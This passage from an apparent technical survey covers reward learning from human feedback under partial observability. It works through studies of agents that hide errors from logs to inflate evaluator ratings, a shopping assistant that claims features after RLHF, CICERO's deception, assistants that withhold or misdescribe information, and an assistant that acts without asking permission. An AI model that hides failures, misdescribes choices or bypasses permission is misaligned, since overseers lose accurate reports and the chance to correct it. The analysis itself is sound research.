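which is 0.3 here. A trusting evaluator therefore gets an agent that skips the work, with a regret of 2, and a distrustful one gets an agent that clutters the log to prove it did the work, with a regret of 0.5. The verbose policy is overjustification in the intended sense, since the agent gives up r on each success to produce the proof. Skipping at t = 0.9 meets both definitions, like the hovering robot. It adds 4.5 of overestimation and removes the 0.25 of underestimation that quiet successes would have caused.

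Policies can also hide or reveal things they did not cause. Lang and colleagues describe an environment where an episode may start at random in state a, b or c. The evaluator recognises c but cannot tell a from b. From a, the agent can go straight to c or pass through b first, and b always leads to c. Suppose, for illustration, that the rewards are −10 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, and that an evaluator who sees one ambiguous step before c thinks a and b are equally likely. From a, the detour through b returns −9 and looks like −9, because two ambiguous steps reveal the bad start. The direct route returns −10 but looks like −4.5, the average of −10 and 1. The trained policy therefore takes the direct route, giving up 1 unit of return to hide bad luck. If the rewards for a and b are instead 10 and −1, the direct route returns 10 but looks like 4.5, while the detour returns 9 and looks like 9.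 The trained policy then takes the detour, giving up 1 unit of return to reveal good luck.

### Do trained policies switch where the formulas predict?

Lang and colleagues tested both thresholds in simulation. The CUDA example has eight possible trajectories, which make 28 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how often a synthetic evaluator with the assumed beliefs would prefer one trajectory to the other. They then fitted a reward model that gives each state one score, using 113,400 training updates, and computed the best policy for those scores exactly. They fixed p at 0.5 and varied r and the evaluator's belief.

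In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy results also matched the formula, except in four settings where the agent installed with verbose output but the formula predicted it would skip the installation.

The form of the reward model probably explains these exceptions, since a sum of per-state scores cannot always match observed return. It can in the CUDA example, because the evaluator is equally suspicious of silence before and after the driver installation. Replacing silence with a visible failure changes the observed return by the same amount in both places, so one score for the failure state fits both. In the NumPy example, a failed attempt without Python looks 1 worse than silence. Once Python is installed, a failed attempt looks 1 + 5t worse, because silence could now mean that NumPy is installed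 as well. At t = 0.5 the two differences are 1 and 3.5, and a single score has to fall between them. The reward model therefore penalizes failure after the Python installation too little, which favours attempting NumPy in close cases. All four mismatches are in that direction.

In the simulations, ordinary reward fitting followed by optimisation reached the policies the theory predicts. The evaluator behaved as the theory assumes, and the learner received exact preference probabilities instead of a finite sample of choices, so the results are not evidence about how people judge logs. Lang and colleagues also ran the examples with a learner that was given the evaluator's beliefs, which avoided some of these failures.

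### What the choice of reference policy does

Lang and colleagues loosely describe the reference policy as the one we would have had without some intervention. In their theorem, it is the policy with the highest true return, and the intervention is limiting what the evaluator can see. Whether a behaviour counts as deceptive inflation or overjustification can depend on the choice of reference policy.

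With p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5, the hidden CUDA attempt is deceptive inflation relative to the open attempt. It is also deceptive inflation relative to doing nothing, even though its true return is 3 higher, because its J_obs is 4.5 rather than −3 and its overestimation error is 1.5 rather than 0. But it is not deceptive inflation relative to a policy that attempts CUDA without the drivers and hides the inevitable failure, because that policy has a larger overestimation error of 3.

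Even the best policy can count as deceptive inflation relative to a worse one. Lang and colleagues show this with four actions, a to d, where the evaluator cannot tell a from b or c from d. For example, suppose the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the evaluator considers both members of each pair equally likely. Then a and b each look worth 3.5, and c and d each look worth 1.5. If half of all attempts at a end up as d, attempting a is worth only 2.5, so b is the best action. It also has the highest observed return, so training picks it, with no regret. But the evaluator overrates b by 0.5 and underrates c, so b is deceptive inflation relative to c.

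The reverse also happens. Let a be worth 3, b −10, c 2 and d 1, and suppose that attempts at d occasionally end up as b. The evaluator values a at −3.5 because of the danger of b, and c at only 1.5, so training picks c, with a regret of 1. An audit would show that the policy is better than it looks but still the wrong one. This is why the definitions are based on comparing errors between policies rather than on whether the errors are zero. Optimal policies can also have positive errors, and they sometimes reduce what a person sees.

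In practice nobody has the optimal policy to compare against. For a language model, a natural substitute is the same model before RLHF, and the accounting above still holds. If evaluators' ratings rise by more than true quality does, overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. When answers are either right or wrong and evaluators accept or reject them, Ē⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and Ē⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. Unlike deceptive inflation, overjustification by definition requires a lower J than the chosen reference policy's.

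### Is it deception?

The definition of deceptive inflation does not refer to the agent's intentions. Lang and colleagues base the name on *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some goal other than the truth. The rise in overestimation error corresponds to the false beliefs, and the rise in J_obs corresponds to that goal.

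Park and colleagues deliberately left intention out of their definition of deception. We usually explain human deception by what a person wants and believes, but it is controversial whether AI systems want or believe anything. They argue that the important question for assessing risk is whether a system regularly behaves in ways we would call deceptive in a human. One of their examples is CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England it would help defend it, and then told Germany they could attack. False beliefs like England's help the system win the game it was trained to win, so they are not coincidental.

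Other researchers have made the same choice. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception* (2025), considers only whether a system's signals lead a receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the system. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a similar account from research on animal behaviour, where scientists also have to describe deception without knowing whether their subjects have intentions.

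Many philosophers would object to the word "deceptive" here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, to deceive in the traditional sense is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Without a condition like this, a white object that looks red under a certain light would be deceiving us. Some philosophers accept that people can deceive by accident, but many others say "mislead" when the false belief may be unintended. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this distinction to AI research, noting that accidentally misleading someone is not deception on the standard view. Lang and colleagues could have used the more neutral word "misleading", which they already use for an increase in either error.

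The example of the white object doesn't refute Park and colleagues' definition, because light isn't pursuing anything. The hidden CUDA attempt also differs from a trick of the light, because the added command does nothing except remove errors from the log, and training selects it only because of what the evaluator will conclude. Training stops selecting it when the evaluator's suspicion is above 5/(5 + r).

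Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asks for roughly this kind of evidence. A system could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and deny it, which would look like deceit even though nothing selected the denial for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore asks whether a preference for a false report changes with the advantage of misleading the recipient. Shkolnikov considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did.

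In the CUDA example, the training process passes Shkolnikov's test but the trained policy does not. Training produces hiding when hiding increases the reward and open logging when it doesn't. The trained policy only maps each state to an action and contains no information about the evaluator. If the evaluator became suspicious after training, the agent would keep hiding errors until someone retrained it.

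"Deceptive" fits the NumPy example less well, because the agent only skips a step and the evaluator overestimates the return out of optimism. People can deceive by staying silent, but we would normally want to know whether they meant to before calling it deception. The definition applies equally to an agent that suppresses error messages and one that leaves work undone. It also doesn't strictly measure false beliefs. An evaluator who wrongly thinks the agent installed CUDA with the open command has a false belief but no overestimation error, because both kinds of success are worth 11. Conversely, one who gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.5 overestimates its return without being convinced of anything false.

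Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a different label, "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech produced without regard for the truth. They tested a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the feature was present 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The association between the assistant's information and its claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and concluded that it had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had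 become confused about it.

The reward in Lang and colleagues' examples is well described as indifferent, because it gives a silent log the same score whatever happened. Indifference describes the resulting behaviour less completely, because the policy prefers the command that hides errors, so its choice depends on what the evaluator will see.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn more generally against unwarranted mentalistic language in AI research. They compare recent claims about scheming AI systems to the 1970s experiments on teaching apes sign language, where researchers saw grammar in signs that trainers had unconsciously prompted. In Lang and colleagues' examples the mechanism is fully known, so the theorem doesn't depend on the word "deceptive". But the word could affect which remedies people try. Park and colleagues recommend research on "lie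 detectors" that compare a model's outputs with its internal representation of what is true. Such a detector would find nothing useful in the CUDA agent, whose policy is a table of actions, while a log that always recorded errors would remove the incentive to hide them. The detector might find something in the shopping assistant if the multiple-choice probabilities reflect what the model represents as true.

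## When the best policy also withholds observations

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant with the correct goal would sometimes withhold information. So although the CUDA agent hid its errors because its reward was flawed, hidden information is not always a symptom of a flawed reward.

### An assistant that shares the person's goal

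A partially observable assistance game has two players, a person and an assistant, who receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state, both players' actions, and a parameter θ that describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. Each player sees part of the state and acts on their own history of observations. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher J.

The assistant can learn about θ from what the person does, but its reward is the true return rather than the person's approval, which changes its incentives. Suppose the assistant tries to install CUDA on a machine where logging is off, and succeeds half the time. The person can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a log, the person runs it only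 after a success, for an average of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on and reveals its failures.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds that assistance games remove incentives for deception. Such games do remove the incentive to win approval for bad work, but they leave other reasons to withhold information.

### What counts as interference

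One signal is at least as informative as another if we could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, possibly using randomness. A full log is strictly more informative than a censored one because we can produce the censored log by deleting the error messages, but can't reconstruct the full log from it. An action interferes with observations if the assistant has another action that affects the state and the immediate reward in the same way but always gives the person a strictly more informative signal. This excludes cases where the assistant gives up information to get something else, such as a faster installation.

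If the person can work out everything the assistant sees, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference. Emmons and colleagues prove this by noting that a person with the fuller signal can censor it themselves and act as before, so the extra information cannot lower the best achievable J. The proof also assumes that the person plays optimally. Interference can become necessary if the person plays suboptimally or the assistant has private information.

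### Hiding options the person should not choose

In one game, a person asks for a list of which of the ten existing CUDA versions are available. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the rest of the software. The assistant can remove versions from the list before the person installs one that is still on it. Installing a version that is available and compatible is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

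Emmons and colleagues make every combination with at least one usable version equally likely. If the assistant always shows the full list, the person picks a usable version 53% of the time. If it removes the incompatible versions, the person always succeeds, even without knowing about the filtering. J therefore rises from 0.53 to 1, and every optimal pair involves interference. Someone who mistakes a filtered list of two versions for the full list would underestimate this policy, because they would give each version a 2/3 chance of working when both are certain to work.

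The assistant filters the list because it has no other way to share what it knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages, some optimal pair of policies avoids interfering with the person's observations. They add that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

The filtered list is less informative only to someone who doesn't know how the assistant filters. Someone who knows can infer that the listed versions are compatible, which the full list would not have told them. Emmons and colleagues therefore give a second definition of interference, which compares whole policies and assumes the person knows the assistant's policy. Every game has an optimal pair of policies without interference in this second sense. A person who knows the assistant's policy can also assign correct probabilities to states even when the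 assistant hides things, which is why the paper uses the term "interference" rather than "deception".

### Misdescribing a choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. In another game, a person chooses between two computers for a job, and the assistant later chooses one for them. To the person, the choice between an AMD and an Intel processor is worth up to 1, and the choice between a machine built for graphics processors (GPUs) and one built for ordinary processors (CPUs) is worth up to 10.

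Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines, one AMD and one Intel, and the person's preferences are equally likely to go either way. If the assistant describes the machines correctly, the person picks the preferred brand and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about GPUs, so its later guess is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant falsely describes one as a GPU machine, the person's choice reveals whether they prefer CPUs or GPUs. The person gets the preferred brand only half the time, but the assistant's later choice is always right, for an average total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

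This depends on the person taking the machine that looks better. An optimal person could get the same 10.5 from correct descriptions by using a code, such as picking the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs". Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible unless the person and the assistant have agreed on it. They also prove that interference is unnecessary if both players can send each other messages. The assistant could then ask what the person prefers, although asking before every decision would be tedious.

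### A person who makes mistakes

Interference can help even if neither player has private information and the person knows the assistant's policy. Suppose a person must choose between two flags for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show either the full manual, which gives both values, or a summary, which only identifies the better flag.

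A perfectly rational person would do equally well with the manual or the summary, but a Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With β = 1 and the manual, the person picks the better flag 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73.1% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average return of 0.5 × 6.99 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 3.86. The summary raises the average return to 3.93 because it hides whether the better flag is worth 7 or 1. The person acts on the flag's expected value of 4 and picks it 98.2% of the time.

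Emmons and colleagues prove that such a game exists for every positive β. Within a single game, however, the best action depends on β:

| β | J with the manual | J with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.26 | 2.92 |
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 1.3 | 3.89 | 3.98 |

The switch happens at a β of about 0.77. Surprisingly, the assistant should give the full manual to the less reliable person, because that person makes many mistakes either way and the manual reduces them when 7 is at stake.

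Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but in their model the person reads both documents perfectly, and the result comes entirely from the Boltzmann rule.

### How much to hide

Another simulation used a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second number for some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, starting with those whose second number it expects to be lowest. The person then chooses among the rest using the Boltzmann rule and the numbers they can see.

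The result for each setting was averaged over 30,000 runs. When the person chose almost at random (β = 0.01) and the assistant saw two numbers, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which left the person no choice. When people chose more reliably, hiding too many products wasted what they knew. An assistant with no private information did worse with every product it hid. Assistants had more reason to hide products as their private information increased.

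For a person who always picks the highest number they can see, we can calculate the average returns exactly:

| Numbers the assistant sees | Hide 0 | Hide 1 | Hide 2 | Hide 3 | Hide 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

Even an assistant that sees all five numbers gains only 0.08 by hiding products from this person. The experiment had no human participants, so it is not evidence about how much real assistants should hide.

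### Why J has to be compared

Lang and colleagues also point out that, when a policy is trained on a reward model, the evaluator's error and the policy's regret can vary independently. Their four-action example, two cases of which appeared above, covers every combination of the two. As before, a looks like b and c looks like d, so each outcome looks worth the average of its pair. The numbers are again illustrative.

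| Values of a, b, c, d | Risk | Training picks | True value | Apparent value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −10, 2, 1 | d ends as b 1% of the time | c | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3, −10, 2, 4 | d ends as b 1% of the time | c | 2 | 3 | 1.86 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | a ends as d 50% of the time | b | 3 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | b ends as d 50% of the time | a | 4 | 3.5 | 0 |

The first two rows differ only in the value of d. Raising d from 1 to 4 makes the evaluator overestimate c instead of underestimating it, but training picks c in both cases because of the danger of b. We therefore can't tell from the direction of the evaluator's error whether training went wrong, or why.

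Hidden observations and overrated work are reasons to investigate a policy, but they don't show that any return was lost. Accurate ratings don't guarantee a good policy either. In the NumPy example, the evaluator rates the verbose policy correctly, but the quiet policy is better. To tell whether a policy falls short, we have to compare its J with that of the best available alternative over the whole task. In the game with the two computers, someone who checked only the first choice would wrongly conclude that interference had lost the person 0.5.

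### If the assistant misunderstands the person

All these results assume that the assistant correctly predicts how the person will respond. If it doesn't, interference can easily do harm. In the manual example, showing the summary gains at most 0.09 at any β but can lose as much as 0.34. An assistant that is unsure of β should probably show the manual.

In the game with the two computers, misdescribing a machine is better than describing it honestly only if the assistant then infers the right preference more than 55% of the time. It could do much worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that a learner that is wrong about which options a person could have chosen may, in the extreme case, infer the opposite of what the person wants. For example, a person who prefers GPUs but has used up their GPU quota would pick the CPU machine. The assistant, unaware of the quota,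 would then choose a CPU machine for the later job too, and the total would be 0.5 instead of the 6 expected from an honest description.

There is good evidence that such models are often wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues compared several models of people building houses in the video game Minecraft. After three minutes, a model that approximated Boltzmann rationality had finished 79% of a house, while real participants had finished 25%. It also predicted the participants' actions much worse than models trained to imitate people. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrational behaviour itself did.

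Relying on a code instead of interference is also risky, because the assistant has to assume that the person is sending signals. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that in any game with a shared payoff, wrongly assuming that a person is teaching never gives a higher payoff than wrongly assuming that they aren't. In data from 60 people moving through grids of safe and dangerous tiles, a learner that assumed people were teaching did no better than one that didn't, even when they were trying to teach. The paper also shows that a model can predict behaviour better and still infer goals worse, so good predictions are not enough to validate it.

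Other results are more encouraging. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, construct small errors in the human model that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward, but also find reasonable assumptions under which the reward error grows at most linearly with the model error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that a robot is easier to correct if it expects signals from the person. In their block-building game, a robot that ignores signals and is more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape will build it whatever the person does next. Both players see the whole state, so the game doesn't test what happens when the assistant can hide information.

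A person might also want to keep control even if that lowers J. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. Old code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, modern code is worth −5 on version 1.0 and 5 on 2.0, and running nothing is worth 0. If the assistant always asks permission, the best J is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, J is 1.75. The optimal assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational. The paper also shows that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

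The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict interference, even though interference doesn't prove that return was lost. An assistant that hides information also removes evidence the person could have used to notice its mistakes. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them. This would do little harm in the CUDA version game, where marking the incompatible versions would work as well as removing them. It would not work in the manual example, where the extra information itself lowers the return.

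## When the reward learner cannot see the full state

A reward model can also go wrong even when the evaluator judges every trajectory correctly. The model's inputs may leave out something the judgements depend on, and then no way of scoring those inputs can reproduce the judgements. Showing the evaluator more would not help, because the model is missing the information, not the evaluator.

### Two histories that end in the same observation

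A robot controls a valve it cannot see by sending the commands "open" and "close". Each command leaves the valve in the intended position 90% of the time, regardless of its previous position. To keep the valve from sticking, the robot sends each command once per run, in either order, and then reports that it has finished. The run is worth 1 if the valve is open when the robot reports and 0 if it is closed.

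The robot sees the same blank wall when it reports, whichever order it chose, but the valve is open with probability 0.9 if "open" came last and 0.1 if "close" did. This is called aliasing, and the identical squares in the corridor were another example.

An evaluator who understands the valve values the runs at 0.9 and 0.1, and with β = 1 prefers the better one 69% of the time. A memoryless reward model, which scores each step from the current observation and action, predicts 50%, because both runs contain the same steps in a different order and get the same total whatever the scores are. Training a policy on this model therefore doesn't favor sending "open" last. If the policy picks the order at random, its J is 0.5 instead of 0.9.

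A belief-based reward model scores the learner's belief state b instead of the observation:

r(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a), summed over hidden states s.

If μ is the unknown value of an open valve, the two reports now score 0.9μ and 0.1μ, a difference of 0.8μ. Unlimited comparisons show that this difference is 0.8, so the learner correctly infers that μ = 1.

A reward model that takes the whole history as input could also distinguish the runs, but it would have to use the comparisons to learn what each history implies about the valve. With belief states as input, that knowledge comes from a model of the environment, which the learner can fit to unlabeled logs.

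### From an environment model to a reward

Errors in the environment model carry over to the reward, and Zolnouri and Cayci work out by how much. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fit an environment model to logs of actions and observations. It consists of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next hidden state, and Φ(o | s), the probability of each observation in a given state.
2. Go through every trajectory that evaluators compared, and update the belief state after each action and observation.
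3. At each step, average the reward features under the belief state. The features are known numbers that describe a state and action, and the reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights μ.
4. Add up the averaged features along each trajectory, and subtract one trajectory's total from the other's.
5. Choose the weights, up to a maximum size, that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry rule.

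The update in step 2, called a Bayesian filter, is the same belief-state update as in the corridor:

b′(s′) = Φ(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z,

where the sum is over s and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the robot also has a lamp that is green 80% of the time when the valve is open and 40% of the time when it is closed, and is otherwise red. After "open", the predicted probability that the valve is open is 0.9. A green lamp raises it to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.04) = 0.95, and a red one lowers it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75.

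Suppose that, in the learned model, commands work only 70% of the time. The belief after a green lamp is then 0.82 instead of 0.95, and after a red lamp 0.44 instead of 0.75. The error was 0.2 before the lamp, so a green lamp reduces it to 0.12 and a red lamp increases it to 0.31. Bayes' rule can therefore amplify an error. Over a long trajectory, each update carries over the error from the previous one and adds new error.

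### When belief errors stay bounded

Zolnouri and Cayci limit this accumulation using two measures of overlap. To calculate κ_P, we take two hidden states and one action, and add up the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible next state. κ_P is the lowest total over all pairs of states and all actions. It is 1 if every action erases the past, and 0 if some action never takes some pair of states to the same place. κ_Φ is the corresponding overlap between the observations that two states produce. The errors stay bounded on average if

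α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1.

When κ_P = 0.8 and κ_Φ = 0.5, α is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which passes. When both are 0.5, α is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, which fails. Zolnouri and Cayci give a four-state example with overlaps of 0.71 and 0.32. There α is 0.88, which passes narrowly.

If the condition holds, the expected error in the belief state after t steps is at most c(1 − α^t) / (1 − α), where c is the most error the wrong model can add in one step. This never exceeds 2c when α = 0.5, or about 8.4c in the four-state example. When α = 1.25, the same expression reaches 343c after 20 steps. It soon exceeds 1, the largest error a probability can have, and then no longer limits the error.

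Beliefs can still be right when the condition fails, since Zolnouri and Cayci describe it as sufficient rather than necessary, and as conservative when transitions are nearly deterministic. But it excludes many cases. The valve passes easily because both commands overwrite its position, which makes κ_P = 1 and α = 0. If we add an action that leaves the valve in its current position, κ_P falls to 0 and, because the lamp's overlap is 0.6, α rises to 2.2. A user's goals also persist from one message to the next, so the condition is a poor fit for the assistants that motivate the paper.

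More informative observations also make the condition harder to meet, because they lower κ_Φ. They move the belief further at each step, so a wrong model can cause larger errors, even though such observations normally make the state easier to infer.

### What more comparisons cannot fix

The bound on the reward error has three parts. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

√d / (ρ√N) + TBε / √ζ + R√ζ.

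The first term is sampling error, which depends on the number of comparisons N and the number of reward features d. The second comes from wrong belief states, where ε is the average belief error along a trajectory, T is the trajectory's length and B is the maximum size of the features. The third comes from regularisation of strength ζ, which the proof requires because the comparisons may not test every feature. R is the maximum size of the weights.

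More comparisons shrink only the sampling error. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to the belief error ε, which makes the other two parts shrink with √ε, so halving them requires cutting ε to a quarter. More comparisons also slightly raise the guaranteed level of ε, because the guarantee must hold for every trajectory in the data at once.

The factor ρ measures how much a comparison reveals in the worst case. It is about 0.1 when TBR = 1 but only 0.00005 when TBR = 5, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a difference.

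The valve example shows the error that remains even with unlimited comparisons. Without the lamp, a learned model in which commands work 70% of the time gives beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3. These beliefs differ by 0.4, but the true difference to be fitted is 0.8, so the fit gives μ = 2 instead of 1.

More logs would not correct the environment model either, because without the lamp the robot's observations are the same whether commands work 90% or 70% of the time. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, prove a more general limit by constructing two environments that produce the same distribution of observations under every sequence of actions, although their hidden states change in different ways. Their learning method recovers the tiger problem completely, because listening distinguishes the two doors, but in general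 it recovers only the transitions between groups of states that look alike. Zolnouri and Cayci avoid the problem by assuming that the logs contain enough information to identify the environment model near its true parameters.

Their theorem also assumes that evaluators compare expected rewards under the exact belief state, which means they know how the environment works but see no more of it than the learner does. An evaluator who could see the valve would instead compare the actual outcomes. In 18% of comparisons, both runs would end with the valve in the same position, and the evaluator would choose at random. With β = 5, this evaluator would prefer the run with "open" last 89.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.43 instead of 0.8. The recorded rate is an average of sigmoids, as it was when the evaluator's observations were random. A better-informed evaluator can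 therefore make the fitted reward less accurate.

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the steps separately in simulation:

- **Belief states.** They ran a true and a slightly wrong model of environments with 20 hidden states on the same histories. The difference in belief rose at first and then levelled off within 25 steps. It was larger when α was larger, and grew roughly in proportion to the error in the model.
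- **Environment model.** They fitted five environments, screened to meet the theory's conditions, using 80,000 logged trajectories of 200 steps for each fit. Starting from estimates already near the truth, 20 updates reduced the median error to 42% of its initial value. Progress then stalled, while an idealised version with unlimited data reached 29%.
- **Reward.** They set the belief error directly, at levels from 0.05 to 0.30, and generated between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The reward error fell as comparisons were added, and was generally higher when the belief error was higher.

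The reward simulation used neither an environment model nor a filter, so none of the three ran the whole procedure. All the choices were synthetic.

Zolnouri and Cayci also leave policy optimisation to future work, so they give no bound on regret. They do bound the error in J for a fixed policy, but this bound is never tighter than the one their limits on weights and features already imply. Its regularisation term alone is as large as the biggest difference in J that those limits allow.

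### When the hidden state is the evaluator's

In the setting of Kausik and colleagues, the learner sees the environment's full state s but not the evaluator's internal state u, such as a reader's confidence that a text will eventually make a point. The internal state at each step depends on everything that has happened so far, and the reward r(s, u, a) depends on both states and the action a.

The paper studies two kinds of feedback. With cardinal feedback, the evaluator rates a single trajectory, for example as good or bad. With dueling feedback, the evaluator compares two trajectories, and the answer depends on the difference between their rewards. The evaluator can give either kind at several points during a trajectory or only at the end.

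A policy that ignores the internal state can earn a much lower return. Suppose a user sends three messages, each either neutral or "I understand". The first is neutral, and the others are equally likely to be either. The user is satisfied only if the assistant gives full explanations until the first "I understand" and short answers from then on. An assistant with memory always succeeds. Without memory, it can't tell whether a neutral third message calls for a full explanation or a short answer, because the second message may have been "I understand". The third message is neutral half the time, and the assistant then fails half the time, so its best J is 0.75. Kausik and colleagues use an abstract version of this example to prove that memoryless policies can fall short of policies with memory by at least 1/4, even if they can act differently at each step.

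Treating the entire history as the state would solve this, but with 10 states, 10 actions and 5 steps there are 10 billion histories. Kausik and colleagues use the fact that the visible state still follows ordinary transition probabilities, so only the reward has to be learned from histories. How hard that is depends on the feedback. For example, a four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations. If it clicks after each correct digit, 40 attempts are enough, but if the only feedback is whether it opens, any algorithm may need thousands. Intermediate feedback helps because it reveals the internal state one step at a time.

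Their guarantees assume that the internal state is a fixed function of the visible history. A reader who arrives in a bad mood for unrelated reasons violates this assumption, and the mood becomes hidden context in the comparisons.

Dueling feedback creates a further difficulty for algorithms that learn while serving users. Kausik and colleagues prove that, unless all policies are equally good, we can't reuse an algorithm designed for cardinal feedback by treating a pair of policies as one policy and the preference between them as its score. The expected score of a pair is J(π₁) − J(π₂), so maximizing it means pairing the best policy with the worst.

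Suppose the two policies for fetching a glass have J = 2 for the careful one and J = 1.4 for the quick one. A successful algorithm would keep pairing them, because that gives the largest difference. But users experience both, so the average return is 1.7 and the regret is 0.3 per round. Total regret therefore grows linearly, reaching 300 after 1,000 rounds. If it were sublinear, the average regret per round would approach zero.

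To fix this, the algorithm drops every policy that can no longer be the best under any model consistent with the data. It then picks the remaining pair whose difference in J is most uncertain, so either policy could still be the best and the comparison is still informative. Kausik and colleagues prove that the total regret then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

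This failure occurs even if the evaluator has no internal state. It doesn't affect a developer who fits a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons and deploys a single policy, because then no user has to receive the worse option.

### Separating reward error from other losses

Even if we know that a policy earns less than an agent with full information would, the reward model may not be to blame. We can split the shortfall of a trained policy π into three parts:

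J_full − J(π) = [J_full − J_class] + [J_class − J(π_true)] + [J(π_true) − J(π)].

J_full is the best return with the full state visible. J_class is the best return in π's policy class. π_true is the policy that the same training procedure would produce with the true reward. The brackets therefore contain the losses from the policy's limited view or memory, from imperfect training, and from the reward model. Regret, as defined earlier, covers only the last two.

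The training loss can be the largest of the three losses. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies a system simple enough to calculate the other two exactly. An agent sees and pushes one coordinate, v, which is also pushed by a hidden coordinate, z. The cost combines v² with the square of the agent's push. The policy pushes v back towards zero with strength kv. The agent learns from the true cost, so there is no reward model.

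| Controller | Cost |
|---|---|
| Best with full observation | 0.1989 |
| Best memoryless policy (k = 1.65) | 0.2196 |
| Where actor-critic learning settles (k = 24.79) | 0.2964 |

The best memoryless policy has a cost 10.4% higher than full observation, and learning settles on a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless policy. Almost four-fifths of the total excess over full observation therefore comes from training.

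The algorithm is a standard actor-critic method, in which a critic estimates future costs from v and an actor adjusts the policy to reduce them. In the basic version, the critic learns from the cost of one step plus its own estimate for the next step. Because of z, v fluctuates persistently even when the policy pushes back. The critic has no term for z, so it fits this persistence by greatly overestimating how steeply cost rises as v moves away from zero. At the best memoryless policy, the curvature of its estimate is 16.7 instead of 1.11. In response, the actor makes the policy push back harder and harder.

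The 35% figure is for the point where the average update is zero. Gözel does not claim that real runs converge to that point, but they do move towards it. Six runs that started at the best memoryless policy all left that policy, reaching k = 4.82 on average after 1.2 million steps.

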